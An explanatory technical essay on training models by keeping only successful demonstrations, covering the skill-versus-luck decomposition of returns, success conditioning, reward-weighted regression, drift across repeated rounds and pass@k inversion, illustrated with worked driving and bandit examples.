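# Filtering Demonstrations by Outcome, and How It Can Mistake Luck for Skill

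## Filtering by outcome, and what counts as luck

Filtering demonstrations by outcome means training a model to imitate only those recorded attempts at a task that ended well. The attempts can come from people, other programs or an older version of the same system. Engineers don't have to judge individual decisions. They only need to know how each attempt ended, and a crash, a game score or a failed software test is easy to record. But outcomes depend on chance as well as on decisions, so a bad decision can end well and get copied.

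Suppose two drivers come to the same blind bend. One slows down enough to stop within the stretch of road in view, and the other keeps going at full speed. The road beyond the bend happens to be empty. Both drivers arrive, and both recordings enter the training set as examples of good driving because their outcomes are the same. If a broken-down truck had been around the bend, only the slow driver would have arrived.

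Developers of driving software filter this way. In *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving*, Ceresini, Pirazzoli and colleagues (2026) trained a planner on drives through a simulation of the city of Parma. The simulated drivers differed in cruising speed, aggressiveness and assertiveness in merging. A drive could end in arrival, a collision, a departure from the route or a timeout, and the researchers kept only the arrivals, about 19,000 drives or 35 hours. They call these "correct demonstrations", though a car can arrive without having been driven correctly. That difference probably matters little here, because during data collection the simulated drivers had access to the future paths of all other vehicles, including any hidden around a bend.

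### Terms, and a family of methods

A few terms from reinforcement learning, the study of how machines learn to act from rewards, help state the problem precisely. A *state* is the situation at one moment. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, such as a 70% chance of slowing down at a blind bend. A *trajectory* is the record of all the states, actions and rewards in one attempt, and the *return* is the total reward. When only success matters, the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The *behavior policy*, written π0, is the human or machine policy that produced the recorded attempts.

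*Behavior cloning* trains a model to predict the recorded action from the recorded state. An *outcome filter* keeps or drops a whole trajectory based on how it ended. After filtering, the model is trained on every action in the kept trajectories, including any bad ones, and on none of the good actions in the dropped trajectories.

Several methods build on this. Filtered behavior cloning, as used by Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, clones only the successful trajectories, or the tenth with the highest returns where success is a matter of degree. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning does the same with a language model. The model produces many answers, a test accepts some of them, and training continues on the accepted ones. For *Marathoner* (2026), the developers ran the model Kimi K3 on about 53,000 tasks in each of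 three agent programs, kept the 40,820 runs that passed every unit test, and trained a smaller model on them. Reward-weighted regression, as Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, collects a batch of trajectories, clones them all with each action weighted by the return that followed, and repeats with the new policy. In each round of expert iteration, a procedure stronger than the policy alone, such as a search through possible moves or filtered sampling, produces examples for the policy to imitate. Return conditioning, the idea behind Chen and colleagues' *Decision Transformer* (2021), trains a model on all trajectories to predict the action from the state and the return that followed, and the user then asks the model for a high return.

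All of these methods learn by imitation and use results to determine what to imitate, or how strongly. Except where a search supplies the examples, they credit an action based on what happened after it in a single attempt. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) summarizes the common structure as "learn to act as you would have, given that you eventually succeed" and calls the version with a yes-or-no test *success conditioning*.

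### Splitting a return into start, skill and luck

To judge how much of a result was luck, we need to know what result to expect. The *value* V of a state is the expected return from following the behavior policy from that state onward. Q is the expected return from taking a given action in that state and then following the behavior policy. The action's *advantage*, A = Q − V, is how much better it is than the policy's average in that state. When the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, V and Q are probabilities of success.

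Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, use these quantities to divide the return of any single trajectory into three parts. Write sₜ, aₜ and rₜ for the state, action and reward at step t, and γ for the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Then:

return = V(s₀) + Σ γᵗ A(sₜ, aₜ) + Σ γᵗ [rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)]

V(s₀) is what the start was worth before anyone did anything. The first sum is skill and the second is luck. A luck term compares what an action led to this time with what it leads to on average. Pan and Schölkopf picture the environment as a second player, "nature", who chooses the next state after each action, and luck is then the advantage of nature's moves. (In their version the state and action fix the reward, so only the next state can bring a surprise. The form above also counts a surprise in the reward.)

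The identity holds for every trajectory, not just on average. Because A = Q − V, adding the skill and luck terms of one step cancels Q and leaves rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ). In the discounted sum over all steps, the value of each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The final state has value zero because nothing follows it. The sum therefore equals the return (the discounted sum of rewards) minus V(s₀).

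Q(s, a) is defined as the average of r + γV(next state) over everything that might happen after action a in state s. The luck terms therefore average to zero for each action, no matter who chose it.

The two drivers can serve as an example, with invented numbers and γ = 1. The road goes around the bend, through a junction and on to the destination, where a safe arrival earns a reward of 1. A truck blocks the road just past the bend one time in five, and slow drivers stop in time while fast drivers crash. At the junction, drivers who stop and look always get across, while those who roll through it crash one time in five. The recorded drivers choose each option half of the time at both places. V at the junction is then 0.9, the average of 1 and 0.8. At the bend, Q is 0.9 for driving slowly and 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for driving fast, and V is their average, 0.81.

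| Drive | Start | Skill at bend | Luck at bend | Skill at junction | Luck at junction | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, stops and looks, arrives | 0.81 | +0.09 | 0 | +0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| Fast, rolls through, arrives | 0.81 | −0.09 | +0.18 | −0.10 | +0.20 | 1 |
| Fast, hits the truck | 0.81 | −0.09 | −0.72 | – | – | 0 |

Both arrivals have a return of 1, so an outcome filter treats them alike. The split assigns the slow driver +0.19 of skill and no luck, and the fast driver −0.19 of skill and +0.38 of luck. Luck at the bend averages zero over all fast drives, since four in five gain 0.18 and one in five loses 0.72, but the average is positive over the kept fast drives because the filter has removed those that hit the truck. Even so, the filter shifts the data toward slow driving, because 450 of 500 slow drives arrive and only 360 of 500 fast ones do.

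Both skill and luck depend on whose driving sets the average. If every recorded driver took the bend fast, V at the bend would be 0.72 and the advantage of driving fast would be zero. The road would be as dangerous as before, but the data would contain no better driving to compare with. If everyone stopped and looked at the junction, reaching it would be worth 1, and the fast driver's luck at the bend would be 0.20 instead of 0.18. Skill here means doing better than the recorded drivers did on average from the same state, and those drivers may not have been good.

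No single recording shows V and Q, so Pan and Schölkopf estimate them from data and build a learning method on the split. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, measures luck without V and Q, in a language model that uses software tools. The model attempts the same task 64 times, eight times under each of eight fixed schedules of tool failures. The "luck share" is the fraction of the variance in reward that the schedule explains. It describes a policy on a task, so it cannot show whether a particular attempt was lucky. Sakib also warns that the rest of the variance "is not pure skill", since the same failure can ruin one attempt and leave another unharmed, depending on what the model does next.

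### What people mean by luck

In everyday speech "luck" covers at least four things, and the identity puts them in different places.

Chance in the environment, such as whether the truck was there, is the only kind that inherently belongs in the luck terms. Someone who imitates the fast driver copies the speed but not the empty road, or as Russo puts it, the imitating policy "cannot re-create the luck". Some tasks have no such chance. When a language model writes an answer, the state is the text so far and each action appends a token (a word or piece of a word), so the current state and the action fully determine the next state. Environmental chance returns when the model calls tools that sometimes fail.

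A favorable start is separate from both skill and luck, and is represented by V(s₀) in the identity. A driver who sets out on a dry, quiet morning will probably arrive whatever happens at the bend. An outcome filter doesn't separate this advantage from skill or luck, and it keeps more drives from quiet mornings because more of them succeed.

A success test can also be lenient or mistaken. For example, a test that checks only for collisions passes a driver who ran a red light. The identity doesn't correct for this, because it divides the return that the test recorded, whether or not that return was deserved. If a grader errs at random, the errors go into the luck terms. Sakib simulates this case separately from tool failures, by sometimes marking a correct result as a failure. But an action that reliably produces undeserved passes raises the recorded success rate, so the identity counts it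 as skill.

Finally, a policy can be lucky in its own choices. A language model that answers the same question a hundred times may once use a good approach that it almost never tries. People would call that answer lucky, but the approach would work again if the model repeated it, and it has a large positive advantage in the identity. Keeping such answers is much of the reason for filtering. In Pan and Schölkopf's lottery example, by contrast, two people pick numbers and one wins. The winner may also have picked on a whim, but every set of numbers had the same expected payoff, so the pick has no advantage and copying it gains nothing.

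### Outcome bias in people

People, too, judge decisions by how they ended. Psychologists call this *outcome bias*, and *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) tested it in five experiments. Subjects were told the odds that the decision maker had faced, so the outcome should not have changed their judgment. In the first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to perform a bypass operation on a man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and lengthen his life, but it kills 8% of patients. The decision got an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, decisions that ended well scored 0.70 higher. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count,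 and the seven who said no still showed the bias.

The students might have suspected that the physician knew more than the description included. The third experiment therefore used bets on a fair roulette wheel, where no one can have extra information about the outcome. The thinking behind winning bets was still rated higher than the thinking behind losing ones.

In the fifth experiment, students read about a classmate who twice picked a deck of cards for both of them, with a red card winning $20 each. In one version, the classmate first picked a deck of unknown composition, then switched to an ordinary one. Switching makes sense after drawing a black card from the unknown deck and less sense after drawing a red one, so the classmate who lost had chosen better. Of the 29 students who read about the loser, 12 became less willing to let the classmate choose for them again and 3 became more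 willing. Of the 29 who read about the winner, 1 became less willing and 13 became more willing.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one ending. They rated the decision 1.78 on average when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when the patient died. Unlike Baron and Hershey's students, most of them thought the outcome should count. Only 44 said it should not, and the bias appeared among them too.

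Baron and Hershey point out that someone who knows only a decision's result can reasonably take a bad result as a sign of a bad decision. An outcome filter is in roughly that position, since it has no information about the odds at the blind bend. It also works on many drives at once, whereas the students judged one decision at a time and were given the odds.

Language models can make a similar error when they are given the odds. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) set up 256 artificial tasks, each with a more reliable and a less reliable tool. Eleven models wrote a lesson from a run in which the better tool had failed by chance. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson together with the full record of both tools. It chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases, compared with 0.4% when it read an irrelevant note instead. Most of the effect came from cases where the record did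 not state that failures were independent, and in those cases a recent failure can be a fair reason to suspect a tool. Nakayashiki detected no such effect when the worse tool had succeeded by luck, but the study does not show that lucky successes are harmless. The models sometimes abandoned a good choice after bad luck, and an outcome filter does the same when it drops a careful drive that ended in a crash.

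## What one round of keeping successes does to a policy

With a plain success-or-failure filter and plenty of data, a model trained only on the drives that arrived becomes more careful, though one might expect it to become more reckless. A short calculation shows this, and also how small the change can be.

### The filtered policy, by Bayes' rule

Consider all the recorded visits to one state s. The behavior policy takes action a on a fraction π0(a|s) of these visits, and a fraction Q(s, a) of those go on to succeed. Visits that combine action a with eventual success therefore make up π0(a|s) Q(s, a) of the total. Successful visits of any kind make up V(s). A model that clones only the successful runs learns how common each action is among the successes, which is the ratio of the two:

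π+(a|s) = π0(a|s) Q(s, a) / V(s)

This formula is Bayes' rule, and because Q = V + A, it equals π0(a|s) × (1 + A(s, a)/V(s)). An action becomes more common if it does better than the policy's average and rarer if it does worse. An action with zero advantage keeps its old probability, even if some of its successes are impressive.

Suppose a policy chooses equally often between two options, one of which succeeds 90% of the time and the other 60%. Out of 100 tries of each, 90 and 60 succeed. The better option supplies 90 of the 150 successes, so its share rises from 50% to 60%, and the worse option's share falls to 40%. A model that copies these shares succeeds 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% of the time, compared with 75% before. Keeping only the successes multiplies each option's share by its success rate, Q, divided by the policy's average success rate, V, without anyone having to estimate either.

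### Why luck cancels

All 60 surviving runs of the worse option were lucky, and nothing in their records shows that the option fails four times in ten. Its failures only reduce the number of surviving runs, which would have been 100 if the option always worked. The filter also drops ten runs where the better option was unlucky, but that loss is offset by the 40 runs of the worse option it drops.

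*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) warns that trajectories with a good return "may have only achieved that return due to luck", and that the model never sees the runs in which the same actions ended badly. Both points are true of individual records, but a cloned model learns how frequent each action is among the runs that were kept, and an unreliable action is less frequent there than in the full data. Even in the paper's gambling example, cloning the runs that earned a reward of 1 raises the chance of earning it from 50% to 83%. The average return is still negative, because one of the gambles loses heavily when it fails and the filter ignores the size of the loss. The filter's test differs from the goal, as score cut-offs often do.

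A comparison with REINFORCE, a standard method that adjusts a policy to raise its expected reward, supports the same conclusion. Russo shows that when training starts from the behavior policy, the first adjustment from cloning successes is in exactly the same direction as REINFORCE's. REINFORCE also learns from individual runs that may have been lucky, and the luck averages out over many runs. Further training on the same successes departs from REINFORCE and moves the policy toward π+.

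At least in this basic case, outcome filters select for luck in the runs they keep but not in the policy they produce. The filter doesn't remove the gamble, though, and the model in the example above still picks the worse option 40% of the time.

### How much the success rate rises

Russo gives an example in which filtering barely improves the policy. In a two-armed bandit, the policy makes a single choice between two options ("arms") with different odds of success. One arm succeeds 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%, and the behavior policy pulls them equally often. The arms therefore account for 49.5% and 50.5% of the successes. A model that copies those proportions succeeds with probability 0.50005, compared with 0.5 before. Always pulling the better arm would give 0.505, so filtering closes 1% of the gap.

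The difference between this case and the previous one lies in how much the choice of action matters. Russo measures this with the *action-influence* of a state, the squared coefficient of variation of Q:

I(s) = (standard deviation of Q(s, a) / V(s))²

The standard deviation is taken over the actions the behavior policy chooses, and V(s) is the average of Q over the same actions. Action-influence is zero if the policy always chooses the same action, or if all the actions it chooses work equally well.

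Three cases show the range of effects. In the last, which is hypothetical, one approach always works and all others fail, and the policy tries the working one once in a hundred attempts.

| Case | Success before | Success after | Action-influence | Gap to best option closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49.5% and 50.5%, tried equally | 50% | 50.005% | 0.0001 | 1% |
| 90% and 60%, tried equally | 75% | 78% | 0.04 | 20% |
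| 100%, tried 1% of the time; the rest 0% | 1% | 100% | 99 | 100% |

In every row, the action-influence equals the relative gain in success (0.00005/0.5, 3/75 and 99/1). Russo proves that the two are always equal for a single decision, and that both equal the chi-squared divergence between the new and old policies, which measures how much the policy has changed. This divergence is the squared relative change in each action's probability, (π+/π0 − 1)², averaged over the old policy's actions.

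The proof takes only a few lines. According to the formula for π+, the relative change in an action's probability is A/V. The chi-squared divergence is therefore the average of (A/V)², and that is the action-influence, because A is the deviation of Q from its average V. For the gain, average the advantage over the new policy's actions, which gives the sum of π0 × (1 + A/V) × A. The old policy's average advantage is zero, so only the sum of π0 × A²/V remains. Dividing by V gives the average of (A/V)² again. At every state, then,

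(average advantage of π+) / V(s) = χ²(π+ ‖ π0) = I(s)

The left side describes a policy that switches to π+ for one decision and then returns to its original behavior. Since the right side is a square, the switch can't lower the chance of success. Using π+ for the next decision as well can't lower it either, because the same holds from whatever state the first decision leads to. Continuing to the end of the run gives Russo's corollary that, from every state, the success rate under π+ is at least V(s) × (1 + I(s)), so exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate.

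The road with the blind bend and the junction shows why the corollary includes "at least". Action-influence is 1/81, or about 1.2%, at both places. The new policy drives slowly at the bend and stops at the junction each 56% of the time, up from 50%. Success from the bend rises from 81% to 83.0%, a relative gain of 2.5%, which exceeds 1.2% because the gains at the two places combine.

This identity also lets engineers check a filtered model without new runs. They can set aside some successful runs, compute the chi-squared divergence between the old and new models' action probabilities at each state, add it up over each run and average across runs. In the driving example this gives 2.47%, and the actual relative gain is 2.48%. A model that has barely changed shows that the filter has barely helped, but a large change is less informative because a badly fitted model can also change a lot. Russo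 leaves open how well the measure works in realistic training.

### A cautious step

Many methods in reinforcement learning look for the largest estimated gain within a limited distance of the old policy, known as a *trust region*. The limit is there because the estimates come from the old policy's runs and become less reliable as the new policy moves into situations that the old one rarely met. Engineers normally choose the size of the region. Russo proves that success conditioning is the exact solution to a problem of this kind, although nobody who filters data has to set it up:

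maximize Σ d(s) A(s, π), subject to Σ d⁺(s) χ²(π ‖ π0) ≤ Σ d⁺(s) I(s)

Here d(s) is the average number of visits to state s per run under the old policy, d⁺(s) is the same average over successful runs only, and A(s, π) is the average advantage of the actions that policy π takes in s. The sums run over all states.

The relative changes in probability, π/π0 − 1, and the relative advantages, A/V, each form a vector with one entry for every state and action. Up to a constant factor, the quantity to maximize is a weighted sum of the products of matching entries. The constraint is that the vector of changes can't be longer than the vector of advantages. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum is largest when the two vectors are equal, so the solution is π+, the policy for which π/π0 − 1 equals A/V.

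The data determine the size of this region, which isn't necessarily the best size. A policy with relative changes half as large would solve the same problem with a smaller region. The theorem shows that filtering changes the policy in a good direction, but not that it changes the policy by the right amount.

A limit on chi-squared divergence also makes it especially hard to raise the probability of rare actions. Related methods often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of the distance between two policies. If an action has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the old policy, a new policy can raise it to about 1% with a limit of 1 on the chi-squared divergence, or about 15% with the same limit on the forward KL divergence. Dropping a common action increases the chi-squared divergence much less, so a policy can still concentrate on one action that the old policy often chose.

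Since Q is at most 1 in the formula for π+, one round can make an action at most 1/V times as common. Filtering can therefore amplify rare good approaches most on hard tasks, where V is small. If half of all attempts already succeed, a rare good approach can at most double its share in one round. If only 1% succeed, its share can grow a hundredfold, which is how the last case in the table went from 1% to 100% in one step.

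### Successful runs and future runs

The filter makes states reached by good luck more common in the data, even though that luck cancels out of the action probabilities. Every kept drive got past the bend and reached the junction. The new policy reaches the junction only 91% of the time, because it still takes the bend fast on 44% of its drives and meets the truck on a fifth of those. Russo warns against confusing how often the kept drives visit a state with how often the new policy does, since an imitator can't repeat the luck.

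Someone who used the kept drives to learn about roads would conclude that there is never a truck behind a blind bend. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, describes a similar error in methods that treat good performance as an event and condition on it. When transitions are random, one excellent possible next state can dominate the evaluation of an action even if terrible ones are likely, which produces a risk-seeking policy. *Reinforcement Learning, Optimal Control, and Bayesian Filtering in Data Assimilation* (2026) explains that the mismatch arises because conditioning on future costs generally changes how states appear to follow one another, while a policy can change only the probabilities of actions. Cloning avoids the worst of this because it copies only the actions, and the real road still determines the transitions.

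The mismatch still matters when a model copies the actions imperfectly. Suppose one in 20 fast drivers who meet the truck swerves past it. The new policy will meet the truck while driving fast on about 9% of its drives, but only about 0.6% of the kept drives include a successful swerve, so the model gets few examples of how to handle a situation it will meet fairly often.

Russo's error bound accounts for this with a ratio M. For each state, divide the new policy's average number of visits by the average number in successful runs, and take the largest result. (Russo's main text prints the ratio upside down, but the proof uses it this way round.) With the swerving drivers, M is about 16. Let Δ be the trained model's extra prediction loss on successful runs, compared with an exact copy of π+ and summed over all the steps of a run. The trained model's success rate then differs from that of π+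 by at most

√(M × Δ / 2)

With Δ = 0.02, the difference is at most 10 percentage points when M = 1 and at most 40 when M = 16. These are worst-case bounds, so actual losses may be much smaller.

For text generation, M is exactly 1, because chance enters only through the model's own choices, which it can repeat. A model that chooses every token according to π+ therefore produces only successful answers, with the same frequencies they have among the old model's successes. The bound still requires a very small excess loss per token, because Δ adds up over the whole answer. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, a total of 0.02 allows an average excess loss of only 0.00002 per token.

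It also follows that an exact π+ would be right every time on any question the old model ever gets right, provided the checker always gives the same verdict on the same text. Sampling from π+ is just sampling from the old model until an answer passes. But training can only approximate π+ from a finite number of answers, and developers want the model to do well on new questions, for which they have no filtered answers.

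### What the guarantee needs

The guarantee that the success rate will not fall depends on four conditions.

1. The success test matches the true goal. If it doesn't, the filter still raises the pass rate, but the effect on the goal depends on which actions pass. Russo shows that the new policy's average true advantage at a state equals the covariance between the true advantage and the test's advantage, divided by the pass rate from that state. If worse actions tend to pass more often, the filter does harm. For returns between 0 and 1, keeping each run with a probability equal to its return preserves the goal.

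2. The learner sees what the demonstrator saw. The formula compares actions taken in the same state, and a learner that lacks some of the demonstrator's information lumps different states together. Data from several demonstrators can cause this problem even when the road is fully visible. A driver's earlier behavior suggests how they will drive later, so Russo notes that the state may have to include the history of the run.

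3. The data are ample. The fractions in the formula are long-run frequencies. With only three tries of each option in the 90% and 60% example, the worse option has at least as many successes as the better one about a third of the time.

4. The model fits the filtered data exactly. Russo's error bound limits the damage from an imperfect fit, but the guarantee itself applies only to π+.

Even when all four hold, the comparison is with the policy that produced the data. If many drivers contributed, the new policy does at least as well as the pool as a whole, which may be worse than its best driver. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, had already proved that cloning successes improves on the data for a single goal. They also examined systems that pursue several goals, pool all the attempts and label each one with whatever it happened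 to achieve. Pooling averages the policies for the different goals before the filter reweights the actions, and the averaging can reduce performance by more than the reweighting improves it. In one of their examples, the final policies earned about 13% less reward than the ones that had collected the data. On a standard set of goal-reaching tasks, however, correcting for the averaging brought a median improvement of only 3%. The improvements were 149% and 62% after the researchers skewed the distribution of actions or goals.

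### Better is not the same as best

The 90% and 60% example ends at 78%, although 90% was available. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, extend Russo's corollary to tasks with graded rewards at every step, so the update can't make those policies worse either. They also point out that the update can't introduce an action that the original policy never took. If none of the recorded drivers ever stopped at the junction, filtering can't teach a model to stop there. Repeating the procedure with fresh data can approach the best policy that uses only the recorded actions, but for a single decision with known rewards, choosing the best action reaches that policy immediately.

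Part of the shortfall comes from discarding the failures. In the 90% and 60% example, 100 tries of each option leave 10 failures of the better one and 40 of the worse one. An engineer who keeps both the successes and the failures can divide successes by tries, recover the two success rates and always choose the better option. Sarangi and Sinha (2026), in *Learning from Failures*, use the failures less directly, with a training objective that combines cloning the successes with a term that pushes the probability of successful actions above that of failed ones by some margin. For single decisions, they prove that with a large enough margin and enough weight on cloning, the resulting policy succeeds at least as often as π+, and strictly more often if the actions that can succeed have different success rates. With a small margin, it can do worse than π+. They also construct a task with several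 steps in which π+ beats both versions of their objective at every setting.

A robotics experiment offers evidence for training on failed trials. In *EndoRSI* (2026), a robot practicing endoscope insertion succeeded in 2 of 21 physical trials at first, then in 8, 14 and 17 after successive rounds of retraining. Its developers began including failed trials in the second round. A control version retrained repeatedly on only its own successes leveled off at 3 of 21. But the main robot's first retraining, which raised its score from 2 to 8, also used only successes, together with a new instruction and new execution settings. The instructions changed again in later versions, so the experiment doesn't isolate what the failures contributed. Two successful trials are also far less data than the guarantee requires.

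## Repeated rounds: reward-weighted regression and expert iteration

One round of filtering seldom reaches the best policy that the recorded actions allow, so developers repeat the process. They run the new policy, keep its successes and train on them. With unlimited data, repetition removes the gambles that a single round leaves in place. But if data is limited, it can also remove good options by accident, and these don't return in later rounds.

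### Reward-weighted regression

Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, analyzed a learning rule that Hinton had proposed in 1989. Many such rules follow a gradient in small steps. This one can change a policy's parameters a great deal at once, yet Dayan and Hinton found conditions under which the average return is certain to rise. Their proof treats the rule as a form of expectation-maximization (EM), a statistical method for fitting a model when some of the relevant information is missing. Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, generalized the approach and used it to teach simulated robot arms to follow a path. Each round has three steps:

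1. Run the current policy and record the states, actions and returns.
2. Give each attempt a weight, its return divided by the total return of the batch.
3. Fit a new policy that makes the weighted sum of the log-probabilities of the recorded actions as large as possible.

The missing information is which attempt a randomly chosen unit of reward came from. Step 2 computes the probability that it came from each attempt, and step 3 fits the policy to those probabilities.

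A short argument shows why the average return can't fall. Let p(τ) and p′(τ) be the probabilities of an attempt τ under the old and new policies, R(τ) its return, and J and J′ the two policies' average returns. The weight of an attempt over unlimited data is w(τ) = p(τ)R(τ)/J. Since the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms,

log(J′/J) ≥ Σ w(τ) log[p′(τ)/p(τ)]

The environment's probabilities are the same in p and p′, so they cancel, and only the action probabilities remain. The right side is therefore the gain in weighted log-probability that step 3 maximizes. Keeping the old policy would make this gain zero, so the maximum can't be negative.

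The inequality also covers models that fit the data imperfectly, which Russo's one-round guarantee doesn't. If a new model gives the old policy's successes a higher average log-probability than the old model did, its success rate is higher. Engineers can check whether the log-probability rose by using successes held out of training. In the example with options that succeed 90% and 60% of the time, the average log-probability rises by 0.020 in the first round, which guarantees that the success rate rises by at least 2% in relative terms, and it actually rises by 4%.

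If the policy can take any form, step 3 has an exact solution, which Štrupl and colleagues derive for round k:

πₖ₊₁(a|s) = πₖ(a|s) Qₖ(s, a) / Vₖ(s)

This is the formula for success conditioning, applied to the latest policy. With yes-or-no rewards, failures have a weight of zero and all successes have the same weight, so reward-weighted regression repeatedly clones the successes.

### Convergence with unlimited data

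In the 90% and 60% example, every round multiplies the ratio of the worse option's share to the better one's by 60/90, or 2/3. From an even start, the better option's share after k rounds is

1 / (1 + (2/3)ᵏ)

| Rounds | Better option's share | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% |
| 1 | 60% | 78% |
| 2 | 69% | 81% |
| 5 | 88% | 87% |
| 10 | 98% | 89% |

Each round needs new runs. Filtering the original successes again removes nothing, so the share stays at 60%. In new runs the worse option can fail again, so it would have to be lucky in every round to keep its share. Nearly equal options take much longer to separate. With success rates of 50.5% and 49.5%, the better option needs about 100 rounds to reach a share of 88%.

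Štrupl and colleagues proved that the procedure also converges to an optimal policy in tasks with many steps. No round lowers the value of any state, and values can't exceed a fixed maximum, so the values converge. Once they are close to their limits, each round shrinks the share of an inferior action relative to the best actions by at least some constant factor. The limiting policy therefore takes only actions that are best according to its own values, and any policy that does this is optimal. The remaining shortfall shrinks at least geometrically if the numbers of states and actions are finite, but it can shrink more slowly with continuous actions.

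The theorem has demanding assumptions. The initial policy must give every action some probability. The policy must also be free to take any form in each state, with no function approximation, whereas a neural network that learns something about one state also changes its behavior in others. Each update must use the exact values of the latest policy, which is like having unlimited fresh data every round. The researchers demonstrated the result with an agent crossing a grid of four rooms. They calculated the values directly instead of estimating them from the agent's runs, so sampling luck played no part in the smooth improvement they observed.

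The main theorem also requires positive rewards, and Štrupl and colleagues treat rewards of zero separately. Adding a constant to every return makes the returns positive without changing which policy is best, but it slows learning. If both options earn an extra 1 on every attempt, their average returns become 1.9 and 1.6, and the better option's share after five rounds is only 70%. Peters and Schaal, whose rewards had no lower limit, used an exponential transformation instead. Štrupl and colleagues show that this transformation can change which policy is best.

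### How luck becomes permanent

In practice, each round keeps a limited number of runs. Suppose that two options work equally well, a policy chooses them equally often, and each round keeps n = 100 successes. With exact filtering, both shares would stay at 50%. But a sample of 100 might contain 55 runs of one option and 45 of the other. The new policy then chooses the first option 55% of the time, and the next sample varies around 55%. Nothing moves the shares back toward 50%, because training retains no other record of the earlier rounds. Eventually, one option supplies all the kept runs. The policy then never tries the other, so no later round can include a success with it.

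Biologists call the same process *genetic drift*, in which a gene variant spreads through a small population or disappears from it by chance. *From Understanding Genetic Drift to a Smart-Restart Mechanism for Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms* (2022) applies the term to algorithms that repeatedly sample candidate solutions, keep the best and refit a probability model to them. In these algorithms, drift occurs when random sampling affects the updates more than the objective does.

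If an option's share is p, its share in the next round has an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Let T(p) be the expected number of rounds until one option vanishes. For large n, T approximately satisfies

p(1 − p)/(2n) × T″(p) = −1, with T(0) = T(1) = 0

and the solution is

T(p) = −2n [p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

From an even split this gives 2n ln 2, or about 1.4n rounds. Doerr and Zheng (2019) prove in *Sharp Bounds for Genetic Drift in EDAs* that the expected time grows in proportion to n in an algorithm of this kind, where each candidate is a string of bits and one bit has no effect on the score.

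If one option is slightly better, filtering favors it, but drift can still eliminate it. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give a formula for the probability that a slightly favored gene variant takes over a population. For two options that start at 50% each, it reduces to 1/(1 + e⁻ⁿˢ), where s is the better option's relative advantage. With success rates of 50.5% and 49.5%, s is about 0.02.

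| Successes kept per round | Average rounds until one of two equal options vanishes | Chance that the 49.5% option displaces the 50.5% option |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 40% |
| 100 | 139 | 12% |
| 500 | 693 | 0.004% |

Losing an option that is only slightly better lowers the success rate only a little. When the difference is larger, the better option usually survives unless n is tiny. With four kept runs per round in the 90% and 60% example, there is a 2.6% chance that all four come from the worse option in the first round, which permanently eliminates the better one.

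The relevant n is the number of kept runs for a given decision, which can be tiny even when the data set is huge. For example, a million accepted answers to 250,000 questions average only four per question. Neural networks apply what they learn from one question to similar ones, so the effective n is higher, but it is hard to know by how much.

Doerr and Zheng also analyze algorithms that reduce drift by moving the model only a fraction ρ of the way toward each new sample. Drift then takes about 1/ρ² times as many rounds, while useful learning takes only about 1/ρ times as many. With ρ = 0.1, learning is about ten times slower and drift a hundred times slower. Smaller steps only postpone the loss. Doerr and Zheng cite a proof by Costa, Jones and Kroese that a related algorithm with a constant ρ eventually puts all its probability on a single random candidate.

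A few large rounds carry little risk. If each of five rounds keeps 1,000 successes that involve a choice between two equally good options, one of Doerr and Zheng's bounds gives at least a 99.6% chance that each option's share stays between 25% and 75% throughout. Russo points out that success conditioning doesn't force exploration, so in longer loops a policy that has collapsed onto a few actions may stop improving.

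### Rare correct answers and pass@k inversion

If a model loses one of two equally good options, its success rate stays the same. The loss still matters if some problems need the lost option, or if users can make many attempts and need only one success. Researchers measure success over multiple attempts with *pass@k*, the share of questions a model answers correctly at least once in k attempts.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, examines language models that improve at pass@1 during training but get worse at pass@k for large k, which Zhou calls *pass@k inversion*. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers.) Zhou's model of a question has two modes, a family of correct answers with probability w and a family of incorrect ones with probability 1 − w. A group of G attempts contains no correct answer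 with probability

(1 − w)ᴳ

If each attempt succeeds with probability w, the chance that all eight attempts fail is 43% when w is 10% and 92% when w is 1%. At 1%, most rounds therefore have no success to learn from, although conditioning exactly on success would raise the success rate to 100% immediately.

Missing the correct answer once does no harm by itself. Zhou trained with GRPO, which scores each attempt against the average of its group. If every answer in a group is wrong, they all score the same, so the group has almost no direct effect on the policy. But training on other questions updates the same network and tends to concentrate the model's answers. In Zhou's account, the rare correct answer can then become too rare to sample before training has reinforced it. This wouldn't happen if training used exact averages instead of sampled ones, because it would then strengthen the correct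 answer however rare it was.

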